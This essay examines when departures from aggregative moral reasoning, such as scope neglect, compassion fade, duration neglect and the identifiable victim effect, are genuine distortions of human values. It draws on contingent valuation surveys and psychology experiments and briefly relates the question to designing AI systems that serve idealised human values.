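# When Departures from Aggregative Moral Reasoning Distort Human Values

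## What adding up requires, and what it means to depart from it

Aggregation, in ethics and economics, means judging an outcome by summing the benefits and harms to everyone affected. Most people reason this way in some settings. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example that very low speed limits would save lives, but most people think saving those few lives wouldn't justify slowing down every driver. In other settings, people seem to hardly add at all. They may value saving 200,000 lives little more than saving 2,000, or judge a case entirely by one vivid feature. Psychologists have mostly treated such judgements as errors, while some moral philosophers defend at least a few of them as correct.

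Psychologists call it scope neglect when people's valuations respond little or not at all to the number affected. In the standard example, a survey reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked three groups of people how much they would pay for a programme to keep migrating waterfowl from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answer was $80 in the group told it would save 2,000 birds a year, $78 in the group told 20,000, and $88 in the group told 200,000. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, treats this pattern as a plain mistake and argues that would-be altruists have to correct it by reasoning from the numbers instead of from the picture of one oil-soaked bird.

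It is hard to say what mistake, if any, the respondents are making. They might not care how many birds die, or they might care a great deal and have some other reason for naming much the same sum. And if their concern for the birds does barely depend on the number, someone still has to show why it should. It therefore helps to distinguish departures from distortions. A departure is any judgement that differs from the aggregative benchmark set out below, whether or not it is a mistake. A distortion is a departure that misrepresents what the person values, or what is valuable, and therefore calls for correction.

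The difference matters for the design of AI systems meant to serve idealised human values. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), for example, is a proposal that a very advanced AI act on what humanity would agree in wanting if people thought more clearly. Anyone who builds such a system must decide which human judgements it should carry over and which it should correct. The judgements alone do not settle this because, as *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out, a person making any one judgement may not think of all the values that matter to her.

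### The aggregative benchmark

On the aggregative benchmark, equal harms to n people count n times as much as the same harm to one. If v is the value of sparing one person the harm, and V(n) the value of sparing n people, then

V(n) = n × v

This is a straight line through the origin when plotted against n. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, proposes almost the same rule for human lives: if every life has equal value, then saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. This rule doesn't follow from equality alone.

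Equality here means impartiality, which *Types of Utilitarianism* defines as the view that a given quantity of well-being is equally valuable no matter whose it is. Suppose someone values every rescue of n people at √n × v. She is impartial by any ordinary test, because swapping one stranger for another never changes her valuation, so Slovic's "if" does not rule her out. Yet she values a rescue of 200,000 people at ten times a rescue of 2,000, while the benchmark values it at a hundred times.

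Adding up also assumes separability, which means that the ranking of two options should not depend on people who fare the same under both. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) sort theories of value by a closely related property, whether the value of a world is just the sum of what each individual in it contributes. Total utilitarians think it is, while average utilitarians disagree because they judge a world by its average well-being. On the average view, whether one more moderately happy person makes the world better depends on how happy everyone else is.

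Bystanders can matter in other ways too. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) states a principle of "ratio aggregation", on which a limited loss to one person is acceptable if a large enough fraction of the whole population gains enough from it. If that fraction is one half, gains to 10,000 people can justify the loss in a town of 15,000, but the principle doesn't justify it in a country of 50 million, even though the same number of people gain and have the same amount at stake.

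Impartiality and separability don't settle the shape of the curve, because they bear on which of two rescues is better, and √n × v ranks rescues in the same order as n × v. A straight line also requires assuming that weight does not diminish, so that the two-hundred-thousandth life adds as much as the first. This assumption makes a practical difference when outcomes are uncertain. *Types of Utilitarianism* compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150, and recommends the first because it saves 100 lives on average, against 75 for the second. Someone with the square-root curve would choose the second, because its value is about 6.1 (0.5 × √150), against 3.2 for the first (0.1 × √1,000).

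Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, note that economic and psychological theories suggest diminishing returns as the quantity of a good grows, and that the same curve applied to lifesaving implies less concern for each life as the numbers rise. The curve makes sense for a good that one person consumes, since a fifth sandwich does little for someone who has eaten four. That reason for letting the weight diminish doesn't apply to lives, because each further rescue goes to somebody who has not yet had one. The dollar answers about the birds can be read either way. An economist takes them to measure what the respondent gains from knowing that waterfowl are safe, and that gain could easily level off. The benchmark, if one extends it to animals, concerns what the birds have to lose.

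The curve might also bend upwards. Slovic sketches a rival model in which very large losses count for more than their number, because they threaten the survival of a whole community, so a straight line is too flat. A defender of the benchmark can fairly reply that the collapse of a community also harms the survivors, whom the original count left out. A count can also be too high. A reader commenting on *Scope Insensitivity* observed that a few rescued birds will soon breed until they fill the available niche, in which case the number pulled from the ponds is a poor guide to the rescue's eventual effect. We therefore need to know what n is before we can say that a judgement departs from n × v.

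They also need to know what v is. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, but they still add up value, and Tarsney and Thomas list them among the additive theorists. A prioritarian gives the same loss more weight when it falls on a poor person than on a rich one, so she departs from the straight line whenever the victims differ in how well off they are. People can depart from the benchmark for different reasons, some of which have a worked-out theory behind them.

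### Payment, value and duty

The respondents in the bird survey named sums of money, but V(n) is not a sum of money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get an outcome, moral value is how good the outcome is, and a duty to help is what morality requires of that person.

Desvousges and colleagues treat willingness to pay as bounded by income. To follow the benchmark in dollars, someone who would give $80 for 2,000 birds would have to offer $8,000 for 200,000. The researchers discarded any answer above a quarter of the respondent's income, so they would have excluded an $8,000 offer from anyone earning less than $32,000. A reader who replied to *Scope Insensitivity* made a similar point with swans. At $100 for ten swans, saving 100,000 would take $1 million, which the reader did not have, whatever the swans were worth. For a really large problem, the same reader would look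 for a fair share, reasoning that $50 is the amount to give because it would probably be enough if one person in ten gave that much.

The sum also depends on entitlements. In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson and co-authors explain that who holds the property right determines whether the correct measure is what people would pay for a good or what they would accept as compensation for losing it. The two amounts may differ, even for one person valuing the same flock of birds.

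So a flat payment does not necessarily mean flat moral concern. But it also does not show that respondents' concern rose steeply with the number of birds and that only their budgets kept payments flat. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, reject explanations based on income because the amounts are so small. A limited budget can explain why few people offer $8,000, but not why the average hardly moved from $80. Desvousges and colleagues tested only whether people would pay more for more birds, not whether payments rose proportionally, and they found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

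Kahneman and colleagues also found that, across 37 public issues, average payments ranked the issues much as average ratings of importance did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (perfect agreement would be 1). They infer that both responses express one underlying attitude, and they would expect the number of birds to have little effect on either. This makes it plausible that concern for the birds did not grow with their number. It does not prove it, however, because the correlation compares different issues, not different numbers of the same animal. The fair-share explanation also remains possible, since a household's share of the cost of covering ponds need not grow with the number of birds the covers protect.

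An outcome can also be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. Saving 1,000 is better than saving 999, but she does not necessarily do wrong by saving only 999. On "satisficing" views, which require only that an act do enough good, both rescues may be permissible, so her duty can stay the same while the value of the outcome increases. A respondent could likewise think that decency requires her to pay $80 to protect birds from the ponds, whether the programme saves thousands or hundreds of thousands. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI systems, makes the general point that two people who both care about harm can still hold radically different views about what anyone ought to do.

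Writers on scope neglect do not always keep these quantities apart. In the research project description *Valuing Lives You Can Save*, Slovic, Gregory and Västfjäll say that in a rational world, efforts to protect lives would increase in proportion to the threat. Even a strict aggregator should doubt this. If a phone call would save a thousand people and a year of hard work would save ten others, she should make the call and may well then spend the year saving the ten. The benchmark ranks the outcomes, but how much effort each deserves also depends on what the effort would achieve and what it would require her to give up.

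### Three charges against a departure

Someone who objects to a departure may mean that it differs from the benchmark, that it conflicts with other judgements held by the person who makes it, or that it is morally mistaken. Each claim needs its own evidence, and none of them implies the next.

One programme would save 100 strangers from a fatal disease, and another would save 10,000 from the same disease. On the benchmark, the larger programme is a hundred times as valuable. Ana says it is ten times as valuable. We can tell from this answer alone that it differs from the benchmark.

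Ana can value additional rescues less and less without contradicting herself. Suppose that in every rescue she values saving n people in total at √n, which gives 10 for the small programme and 100 for the large one. If the first 100 people are already safe, she values saving the other 9,900 at 90, the difference between the two. This satisfies the "add-up test", which Kahneman and colleagues take from the economist Peter Diamond as a standard of coherence for payments. Under that test, allowing for effects on income, the price of two things together should equal the price of one plus the price of the other once the first is in hand. The test does not require value to rise in proportion to the number of people saved, and Ana's answers to questions about strangers, diseases and gambles will all be consistent with one another.

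Ben also says "ten times", but he believes that each person's rescue matters just as much no matter how many others are rescued, which commits him to "a hundred times". He can resolve this contradiction by giving up either belief. He might raise his estimate to a hundred, or he might decide that he stated his principle too hastily and that Ana's curve is closer to what he thinks. If her curve is morally correct, his "ten times" was right from the start and his principle was mistaken.

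A moral mistake need not involve inconsistency either. Carla counts her compatriots' lives by the benchmark and foreigners' lives at zero, and never says anything that conflicts with this. Her judgement accurately represents what she values. If it is a distortion, that is because it misrepresents what is valuable. Anyone who claims this has to argue for it on moral grounds, because none of Carla's other opinions count against her judgement.

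A reader who already accepts the benchmark as the truth about morality will find this too cautious, because they will think every departure, including Ana's, is a moral error. That inference is valid, but it depends entirely on the benchmark being correct, and the bird survey is no evidence that it is.

The survey is also weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears. Each respondent considered only one number of birds, so nobody gave two conflicting answers. The survey compares the averages of three different groups, and the $2 dip in the middle is well within the noise. One person could consistently pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, provided she would pay only $8 to save the other 198,000 once the first 2,000 were safe. Kahneman and colleagues find such preferences hard to believe. Discussing a similar result about polluted lakes in Ontario, they remark that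 if the preferences were real, polluters could satisfy the public by cleaning up a small subset of the lakes. Some respondents might still accept the $8 once they saw it spelled out. Others would presumably be embarrassed by it, and for them, paying about the same regardless of the number of birds begins to look like a distortion.

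## How valuation responds to the number affected

The bird survey covers only one kind of good. Other researchers have varied the number of lives a programme saves, the size of a health risk, the number of children in a charity appeal and the area of a river clean-up. In some of these studies people offer less as the number grows, and in at least one their offers grow faster than the number does. To compare the results, we need a measure that works equally well for birds, deaths and square miles.

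### Scope elasticity

Scope elasticity is the percentage change in stated value for a one per cent change in the size of the good. If people offer W1 for n1 units and W2 for n2 units, then

scope elasticity = ln(W2/W1) / ln(n2/n1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. On the aggregative benchmark the elasticity is 1, because doubling the number doubles the value. It is 0 for someone who offers the same sum whatever the number, and negative for someone who offers less to save more. Ana, who valued saving n people at √n, has an elasticity of 0.5.

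In the bird survey, the average payment rose from $80 to $88 as the number of birds rose from 2,000 to 200,000. The elasticity is ln(1.1) / ln(100), or about 0.02, so doubling the number of birds would raise the payment by 1.4%. The true elasticity could be zero, since the differences Desvousges and colleagues found were not statistically significant.

People responded more to a risk in their drinking water. *Scope Insensitivity*, citing a 1995 paper by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, reports that willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the stated risk from chlorinated water rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The risk grew about 600-fold and the payment fourfold, which gives an elasticity of about 0.22, so doubling the risk would raise the payment by about 16%. A proportional response would have raised it to nearly $2,300. People who drink the water also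 have their own safety at stake, so these payments don't cleanly measure how much they value other people's lives. Even with that self-interest, the response was far less than proportional.

Two more results in the same summary are closer to the bird result. Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene (1996) found no effect on valuations when they varied the number of lives saved by a factor of ten. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of those states' wilderness areas than to protect a single one, an elasticity of about 0.06.

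### The shape of the curve

Two averages are enough to calculate an elasticity but not to determine the shape of the curve. According to *Scope Insensitivity*, the usual pattern is logarithmic, meaning each tenfold increase in the number affected adds the same dollar amount. Each curve in the table starts at the $80 people offered for 2,000 birds.

| Curve | Scope elasticity | Payment for 20,000 birds | Payment for 200,000 birds |
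|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (the benchmark) | 1 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Square root | 0.5 | $253 | $800 |
| Logarithmic, adding $4 per tenfold increase | about 0.02 | $84 | $88 |
| Flat | 0 | $80 | $80 |
| Survey averages | about 0.02 | $78 | $88 |

The straight line and the square root both fit people's answers poorly. The survey can't distinguish the logarithmic curve from the flat one, because they differ by only a few dollars and the averages are too noisy. Choosing between them makes little difference to predicted payments, but it affects how to interpret them. A person with a logarithmic curve gives the number affected a small weight, whereas a person with a flat curve answers as if they hadn't read it.

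The logarithmic curve also shows a weakness of elasticity as a measure. If we fit the curve to the drinking-water study, each tenfold increase in risk adds about $4.10 to the payment, almost exactly what a tenfold increase in birds adds. The water study nevertheless has ten times the elasticity, because its payments start at $3.78 and the bird payments start at $80. A low elasticity can therefore mean that people barely respond to the number, or that they respond to it but also pay a large fixed sum for something else, such as the satisfaction of contributing.

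Suppose $79 of each bird payment is a fixed sum of this kind. The rest then rises from $1 to $9, an elasticity of nearly 0.5, about the same as Ana's. There is no direct evidence that the bird payments divide up this way, and the $8 difference may be noise. But the example shows that a payment can have a very low elasticity even when the concern behind part of it does not.

### Lives saved out of how many?

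In a 1997 paper on what they called psychophysical numbing, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and two colleagues varied the number of people in danger as well as the number saved. *Scope Insensitivity* reports that a health programme for Rwandan refugees won far more support when it promised to save 4,500 lives in a camp of 11,000 than in a camp of 250,000. When a disease killed 290,000 people a year, people also wanted a cure to save many more lives before they considered it worth funding than when the disease killed 160,000 or 15,000.

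Scope elasticity cannot describe the refugee result, because the number saved is the same in both camps and the formula would divide by zero. The two programmes have equal value on the benchmark. People responded to the share of the camp that the programme would save, which was 41% in one case and under 2% in the other.

Weber's law, a regularity in perception, offers one model of this. The smallest change that people notice in a weight or a light tends to be a constant fraction of what was there before, so an extra book is obvious in an empty bag and hard to detect in a full suitcase. If deaths work the same way, a toll of D deaths feels as bad as ln(D), and saving s of those people reduces the feeling by

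ln(D) − ln(D − s)

If everyone in each camp would otherwise die, saving 4,500 people has a value of 0.53 in the small camp and 0.018 in the large one. Saving the same number of people is therefore worth about 29 times as much in the small camp.

This curve differs from the logarithmic curve in the table above, although writers often treat the two as one finding. If value is logarithmic in the number *saved*, the first rescues count most, whereas if felt badness is logarithmic in the number who *die*, the last rescues count most. On the second curve, reducing a toll from 11,000 to 10,000 has a value of 0.10, and reducing it from 2,000 to 1,000 has a value of 0.69. Someone with this curve would rather finish off a small problem than make the same absolute progress on a large one. A person could have either curve without the other, and a case for correcting one would not automatically apply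 to the other.

The refugee result may also reflect doubts about the facts. People may have wondered whether anyone rescued in a camp of 250,000 would stay safe while the crisis continued around them. If so, they expected fewer of the 4,500 rescues to last there than in the smaller camp.

### Giving less to more children

On all the curves so far, saving more people is at least as good as saving fewer. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Compassion Fade* (2014) that people sometimes help less as the number in need grows, and that this decline can begin when the number rises from one to two.

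In their first experiment, 208 Swedish undergraduates said how much of 70 kronor they would hypothetically give through the charity Save the Children. Some students saw a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, some saw Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, and some saw both. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together. In a second experiment, 168 students received 70 real kronor for filling in a survey and were invited to donate. They gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. This smaller difference is weak evidence because it is significant at the conventional 5% level only on a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction.

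In a third experiment, the same 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children. Donations averaged 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in a cheek muscle that people use to smile was also highest when there was one child. The researchers take this as a sign that the loss of a positive feeling lowers donations.

These results, with elasticities below zero, look like extreme scope neglect, but the benchmark applies differently to a donor than to someone valuing a bird programme. The programme would save every bird in its description, so a larger number meant a larger benefit. The students chose how much money to give, and the children in the photographs would share it. Fifty kronor buys roughly the same amount of food whether one child eats it or eight do. A student who cared equally about every child would have no reason to give eight children eight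 times as much, and could reasonably give the same amount in each case.

By this reasoning, flat donations are consistent with the benchmark and only the decline departs from it. In the first experiment, students rated their gift as slightly less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one (4.1 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), but Västfjäll and colleagues found that these ratings did not account for the drop in donations.

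The decline also depended on how the researchers presented the children. In another experiment, 131 students each considered one of five hypothetical appeals. When the children were unrelated and appeared in separate photographs, the average offer was 31.8 kronor for one child, 25.9 for two and 20.0 for eight. When the researchers showed the children in a single photograph and called them a family, the average was 32.9 for two and 32.1 for eight. The exact figures are uncertain because only about 26 students saw each appeal. Still, presenting the children as a family raised offers only to about the level for a single child, roughly what we would expect if people gave a fixed amount to be shared among however many children there were.

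Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 students at the University of Oregon to choose between two responses to a chemical leak. Option A carried an even chance of 40 or 60 deaths, for an average of 50. Option B carried an even chance of 150 deaths or none, for an average of 75. About half the students chose B. When B's better outcome was the death of one named engineer, John Davis, instead of no deaths, 34% chose B. With two named engineers, 33% chose it, and with three, 40% did, though the rise at three was not statistically significant.

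The researchers read this as an aversion to losing one identified person, which weakens as the number of named victims grows. But the first change has another explanation. Many students who chose B said they liked the chance that nobody would die, and adding John Davis removed that chance. An experiment that added one *unnamed* death would help separate the two explanations. In either case, naming a victim moved people towards option A, which the benchmark recommends, so people can reach the aggregative answer for reasons unrelated to adding up deaths.

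Västfjäll and colleagues propose a general curve on which the value of saving lives rises, levels off and eventually falls. A later, much larger experiment gives reason to doubt that the fall is typical. Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, showed 1,177 Americans either one or eight children from Darfur. People reported more compassion for the eight, although the number of children explained only about 2% of the variation in their ratings. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how many people would donate from a hypothetical $25, or in how much they would give.

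Slovic and Västfjäll also co-wrote this study, so a rival team's scepticism cannot explain the result. Hagman and colleagues add that when there are more people to help, published effects on giving range from moderate declines, through no effect, to small increases. Compassion fade seems to occur under some conditions that nobody has yet identified. It is much less well established than the finding that payments respond weakly to the number affected.

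### Surveys that pass the test

Governments use surveys to put a value on rivers and wildlife that nobody buys or sells. If people would pay the same for a small clean-up as for a large one, it is hard to know what the survey has measured. Environmental economists therefore run scope tests, which check whether people will pay at least as much for a larger good as for a smaller one that it contains.

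In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose members included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, said that the findings of such surveys should be considered unreliable if they do not respond adequately to the scale of environmental damage. The panel did not say what elasticity would be adequate, and the answer is not obvious.

The weakest requirement is that people not be willing to pay less when more are affected. Researchers often require a statistically detectable increase, but whether they detect one depends on the sample size as well as the strength of the response. With enough respondents, a survey with an elasticity of 0.02 would pass. Passing this test rules out complete indifference to scope, but it doesn't show whether people respond enough to make their answers credible.

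An elasticity of 1 would be too strict a standard, at least for goods that people use. In *Perspectives on valuing water quality improvements using stated preference methods*, Bateman, Keeler and colleagues (2023) describe a region where every lake is polluted. Someone might pay a great deal for the first clean lake, much less for a similar second one, and eventually nothing for another. Bateman and colleagues argue that economic theory predicts this falling value per lake, so it cannot be evidence of a defective survey. Their argument is persuasive for someone who wants a place to swim. It is less persuasive for human lives, or when people are paying to protect animals they will never see.

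The add-up test from the previous section does not require choosing an elasticity, but it needs another group of respondents to say what they would pay for the rest of the good once the first part is secure. If that group offered $80 for the remaining 198,000 birds, instead of the $8 that coherence requires, the two parts would be valued at $160 together and the whole at only $88. The test can therefore show that a survey's answers are incoherent when the elasticity alone cannot.

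In some surveys, the amount people would pay rises far more with the number affected than it did in the bird survey. *Non-use Economic Values for Little-Known Aquatic Species at Risk* compares what households would pay each year to help one species with what they would pay to help a group. For a large improvement, the average was $20.59 for one river species and $77.50 for three. The elasticity is about 1.2, so the payment grew faster than the number of species. For coastal wetlands, the average was $25.11 for one small fish, the pugnose shiner, and $79.98 for five species including it, an elasticity of about 0.7.

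These figures are strong evidence that people answering such surveys don't always ignore quantity. But three species are much easier to think about than 200,000 birds, and people don't value all species equally. They would pay about two and a half times as much for the well-known lake sturgeon as for the obscure species in the survey. The paper also suggests that households asked about several river species may have been valuing the wider benefits of a healthy river, which could explain why their payments rose faster than the number of species.

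### More improvement, or more river

In a large survey of the American Midwest, households responded strongly to one kind of scope and almost not at all to another. *Valuing improvements in the ecological integrity of local and regional waters* (Vossler, Dolph and colleagues, 2023) studied households in the basins of the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers. The team's final report to its funder, *Valuing Water Quality Improvements in Midwestern Ecosystems* (Keiser, Kling and colleagues), gives a sample of 2,000 households from a randomly recruited panel. Each household voted on an average of about nine policies that would improve water quality in exchange for a tax of between $20 and $750 a year for five years. The survey rated water quality on six levels, from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded).

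The policies varied in how much they would improve the water and where. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reproduces the average willingness to pay, in dollars per household per year, to compare it with language models' answers.

| Improvement | Home watershed | Distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every area by one level | $316 | $165 | $300 |
| Raise every area to at least Level 3 | $217 | $95 | $207 |
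| Raise every area to at least Level 2 | $492 | $225 | $463 |

Raising an area to Level 2 brings all the benefits of raising it to Level 3, and more. Households would pay $492 to raise their home watershed to Level 2 and $217 to raise it to Level 3. The ratio is similar for the distant watershed and for the whole region, so households respond to quality in all three comparisons.

The average payment may even be close to proportional to the improvement. Keiser and colleagues report that 4% of the region's land area is at Level 2, 42% at Level 3, 49% at Level 4 and 5% at Level 5. Bringing everything up to Level 3 would improve the average area by 0.59 of a level, and by 1.55 levels if everything reached Level 2. Average payments of $207 and $463 for these improvements imply an elasticity of about 0.8. This figure is rough because the scale only ranks conditions, so one step may not be worth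 as much as another. The average payments also come from a statistical model fitted to the votes, and the form of the model may account for some of the regularity.

Area made no such difference. The whole region contains the home watershed and is roughly 25 times as large, yet households would pay $300 for a one-level improvement across the region and $316 for the same improvement in the home watershed alone. Payments for the other two improvements are also slightly lower for the region. These results are good evidence that the additional area added little or nothing to what people would pay. They are not evidence that people would pay less for the larger area, because none of the three gaps is much larger than its standard error.

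Distance explains part of this. Most of the additional area is far from the respondent's home, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2026) notes some evidence that willingness to pay declines with distance from the improved water. Vossler and colleagues found that people would pay about twice as much for their home watershed as for a more distant one, which they valued at $165. But if households still valued a distant watershed at that amount after their own was clean, adding just one would bring the total to $481, and the region adds an area about two dozen times as large as the home watershed.

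Bateman and colleagues conclude that people become satiated. In their view, a household that would pay $165 for a distant watershed on its own would pay nothing extra for it once the water at home was clean. The team's results at smaller scales fit this interpretation. Households would pay about $150 for a one-level improvement in the small watershed around them, and over $315 when the improvement covered the larger watershed that Vossler and colleagues count as home. The amount households would pay doubled with the first expansion in area and then stopped rising, as expected if people mainly value the water they might visit.

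The same figures also fit the explanation that people pictured cleaner water near home and paid little attention to how far beyond it the policy extended. A separate experiment by Keiser and colleagues makes this explanation harder to dismiss. Payments responded plausibly to spatial scale among people who had first read a script designed to discourage untruthful answers, but scale had no effect among people who had not read it. The team sees the script as a way of getting more truthful answers, and it may well be one. But if a short text can determine whether people respond to scale at all, then a lack of response to scale in some other survey might reflect how the researchers asked the question.

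We can at least rule out the simple explanation that these households were giving a fixed sum to any good environmental cause, because they would pay more than twice as much for a larger improvement in quality. Their indifference to the additional area therefore did not extend to scope in general.

The survey does not directly test the aggregative benchmark, however. Alexander and Kling warn that the 25-fold comparison is only approximate, because respondents' own watersheds vary in size. More importantly, 25 times the area does not mean that 25 times as many people or animals benefit by the same amount. A household might also think that people elsewhere in the region should pay to clean their own rivers. To learn whether the household places no value on those people's clean water, researchers would have to ask how good it thinks the wider clean-up would be, as well as how much tax it would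 pay.

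## How one salient feature stands in for the whole

One explanation for why payments stay flat as the number of birds grows is that people never value the whole outcome researchers describe. Someone asked about saving 200,000 birds may answer from her feelings about one bird dying in oil, which would be the same if the survey had said 2,000. Psychologists have used the same idea to explain why people remember some long medical procedures as milder than shorter ones, and why one hungry child with a name and a photograph might receive more money than millions of unidentified hungry children. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

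### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, describe a general process they call attribute substitution, in which people answer a hard question by answering an easier one about a feature that comes readily to mind. Suppose a survey asks what it is worth to protect 50,000 seabirds. Few people have a figure ready, and working one out takes effort, but the question brings to mind a picture of a bird, and the picture evokes a feeling. The respondent then looks for a sum of money that seems about as large as the feeling is strong, much as she could match the volume of music to the seriousness of a crime. She may not notice that she has changed the question, but if she does, she may adjust her answer or discard it.

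Knowing the correct principles offers limited protection against intuitive errors. In his 2002 Nobel lecture, Daniel Kahneman recalled that in their first paper together, he and Amos Tversky found systematic errors in the casual statistical judgements of researchers well trained in statistics. He places such intuitive judgements between automatic perception and deliberate reasoning.

Psychologists measure the substituted feature separately, because the idea of substitution would explain very little if they could name the feature only after seeing people's answers. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, one group read a sketch of a fictional graduate student, Tom W., and ranked nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. Another group ranked the fields by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. The two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, although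 the likelihood should also have depended on how many students each field had. The first group seems to have judged likelihood by resemblance.

Donors may do something similar when they judge a charity by its overheads, because the share of income spent on administration is easier to find than the good a donation does. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated an earlier study of how people choose between charities and again found a clear preference for lower overheads. But a donor who simply dislikes waste would have the same preference, so the result does not show that donors use overheads as a stand-in for anything else.

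When the question is about a group of things, the handiest feature is often what a typical member is like. Kahneman calls judgements of this kind prototype heuristics, and valuation by prototype is the version that concerns worth. On the aggregative benchmark, n birds are worth n × v. On the prototype model, the stated value is

W = g(v)

where v now stands for how bad the typical case seems and g converts that impression into dollars. The number n does not appear, so the scope elasticity is zero. People who notice the number and adjust for it a little will have an elasticity slightly above zero.

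The Midwestern households who would pay more for better water but not for a larger area fit this model rather well, because only better water changes what a typical stretch of river looks like. Satiation could also explain their answers. Researchers can't tell the explanations apart from the payments alone; they would need to know what respondents pictured.

### The worst moment and the last one

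A painful episode is also a collection of parts. If a person's pain at moment t is p(t), the equivalent of the aggregative benchmark is to add up p(t) over all the moments, so that twice as long at the same intensity is twice as bad. Kahneman's proposal is that people judge the episode by a few representative moments instead, and that a fair approximation is the average of the worst moment and the last:

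remembered badness = (peak + end) / 2

Duration is missing from this formula in the same way that n is missing from the last one. Psychologists call the result duration neglect.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had students hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to repeat one of the trials, about two-thirds chose the longer one.

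Suppose, for illustration, that the pain stays at 8 out of 10 throughout the 60-second short trial. The total is 480, and the average of peak and end is 8. In the long trial, the pain stays at 8 for 60 seconds and then eases steadily to 6 over another 30. This raises the total to 690 but lowers the average of peak and end to 7. The long trial leaves a better memory even though it includes all the pain of the short one and more.

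*Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) reports the same pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later judgements of the total pain followed the worst moment and the last few minutes, and had little to do with the length of the examination, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the tip of the colonoscope in place for up to three extra minutes at the end for half of them, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Those patients remembered the whole examination as less unpleasant than the others did.

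The students' choice is hard to defend as a preference about pain, because they were choosing for themselves and nobody gained from the extra half-minute. The patients' case is less clear. Their memory of the examination lasts longer than the examination did, and a less unpleasant memory may make them more willing to come back for the next one, so a doctor could reasonably accept three more minutes of mild discomfort. Some people also think that how an experience ends matters in itself. People still believe that duration matters in general, and would not call a week of back pain equal to a year of it.

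Scope neglect and duration neglect therefore look like products of one mechanism, which is a large part of the theory's appeal. The evidence for this mechanism is stronger for duration neglect, because researchers in the pain studies recorded feelings moment by moment and could check that the peak and the end predicted the later judgement. In the bird survey, nobody measured what respondents pictured. The two effects also differ morally, since a person who ignores the length of her own pain discounts her own suffering rather than that of other victims. Someone who objects to adding harms across different people could still think that one person's minutes of pain should add up.

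### One child with a name

In 1987 a little girl named Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. The same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, a greater willingness to help a specific, described person than an anonymous group in equal need.

Anecdotes like this one don't show the cause, because a real victim differs from a statistic in several ways at once. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) considered four possible causes. An identified victim is more vivid. Her death is certain unless someone helps, while a statistical death is only probable. People consider her case after the accident, when blame and responsibility are more obvious. She is also the only member of her group, so saving her saves 100% of those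 in danger. Jenni and Loewenstein found strong support only for this last cause, which matches the refugee camp result.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that this was the full explanation, and devised a way to identify a person without giving any information about them. Students each began with $10 in tokens, and half of them lost everything in a draw. Those who kept their money could share it with someone who had lost theirs. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others decided first and drew afterwards. Neither group learned who the partner was. Those who drew the number first gave an average of $3.42, compared with $2.12 among those who decided first.

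They repeated the test outside the laboratory with a request from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. Some donors read that the charity had already chosen the family from a short list, and others read that it would choose later. The first group gave an average of $2.93 of the $5 they had just earned, and the second group gave $2.33. It is hard to see how either difference could reflect a considered value, because the money would do as much good in each case and the donors knew no more about one recipient than the other.

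In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) varied both whether the victims were identified and how many there were. They told 247 Israeli students about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. The same sum would save the one child or all eight. Students said how many shekels they would hypothetically give.

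| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47.2 | 44.1 |
| Age | 26.5 | 47.0 |
| Age and name | 73.2 | 44.7 |
| Age, name and photograph | 83.9 | 43.5 |

Details raised the offers for one child but had no effect on the offers for eight. The individual figures are noisy because each comes from only about 30 students. For example, offers fell by nearly half when students learned a child's age, but this unexpected drop was not statistically significant.

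This design tests the aggregative benchmark better than the appeals in the previous section, where several children would have shared a gift. Here the same fund would save either one life or eight, so a shekel given towards saving eight does eight times as much. By that benchmark, the offers in the right-hand column should have been well above those in the left-hand column.

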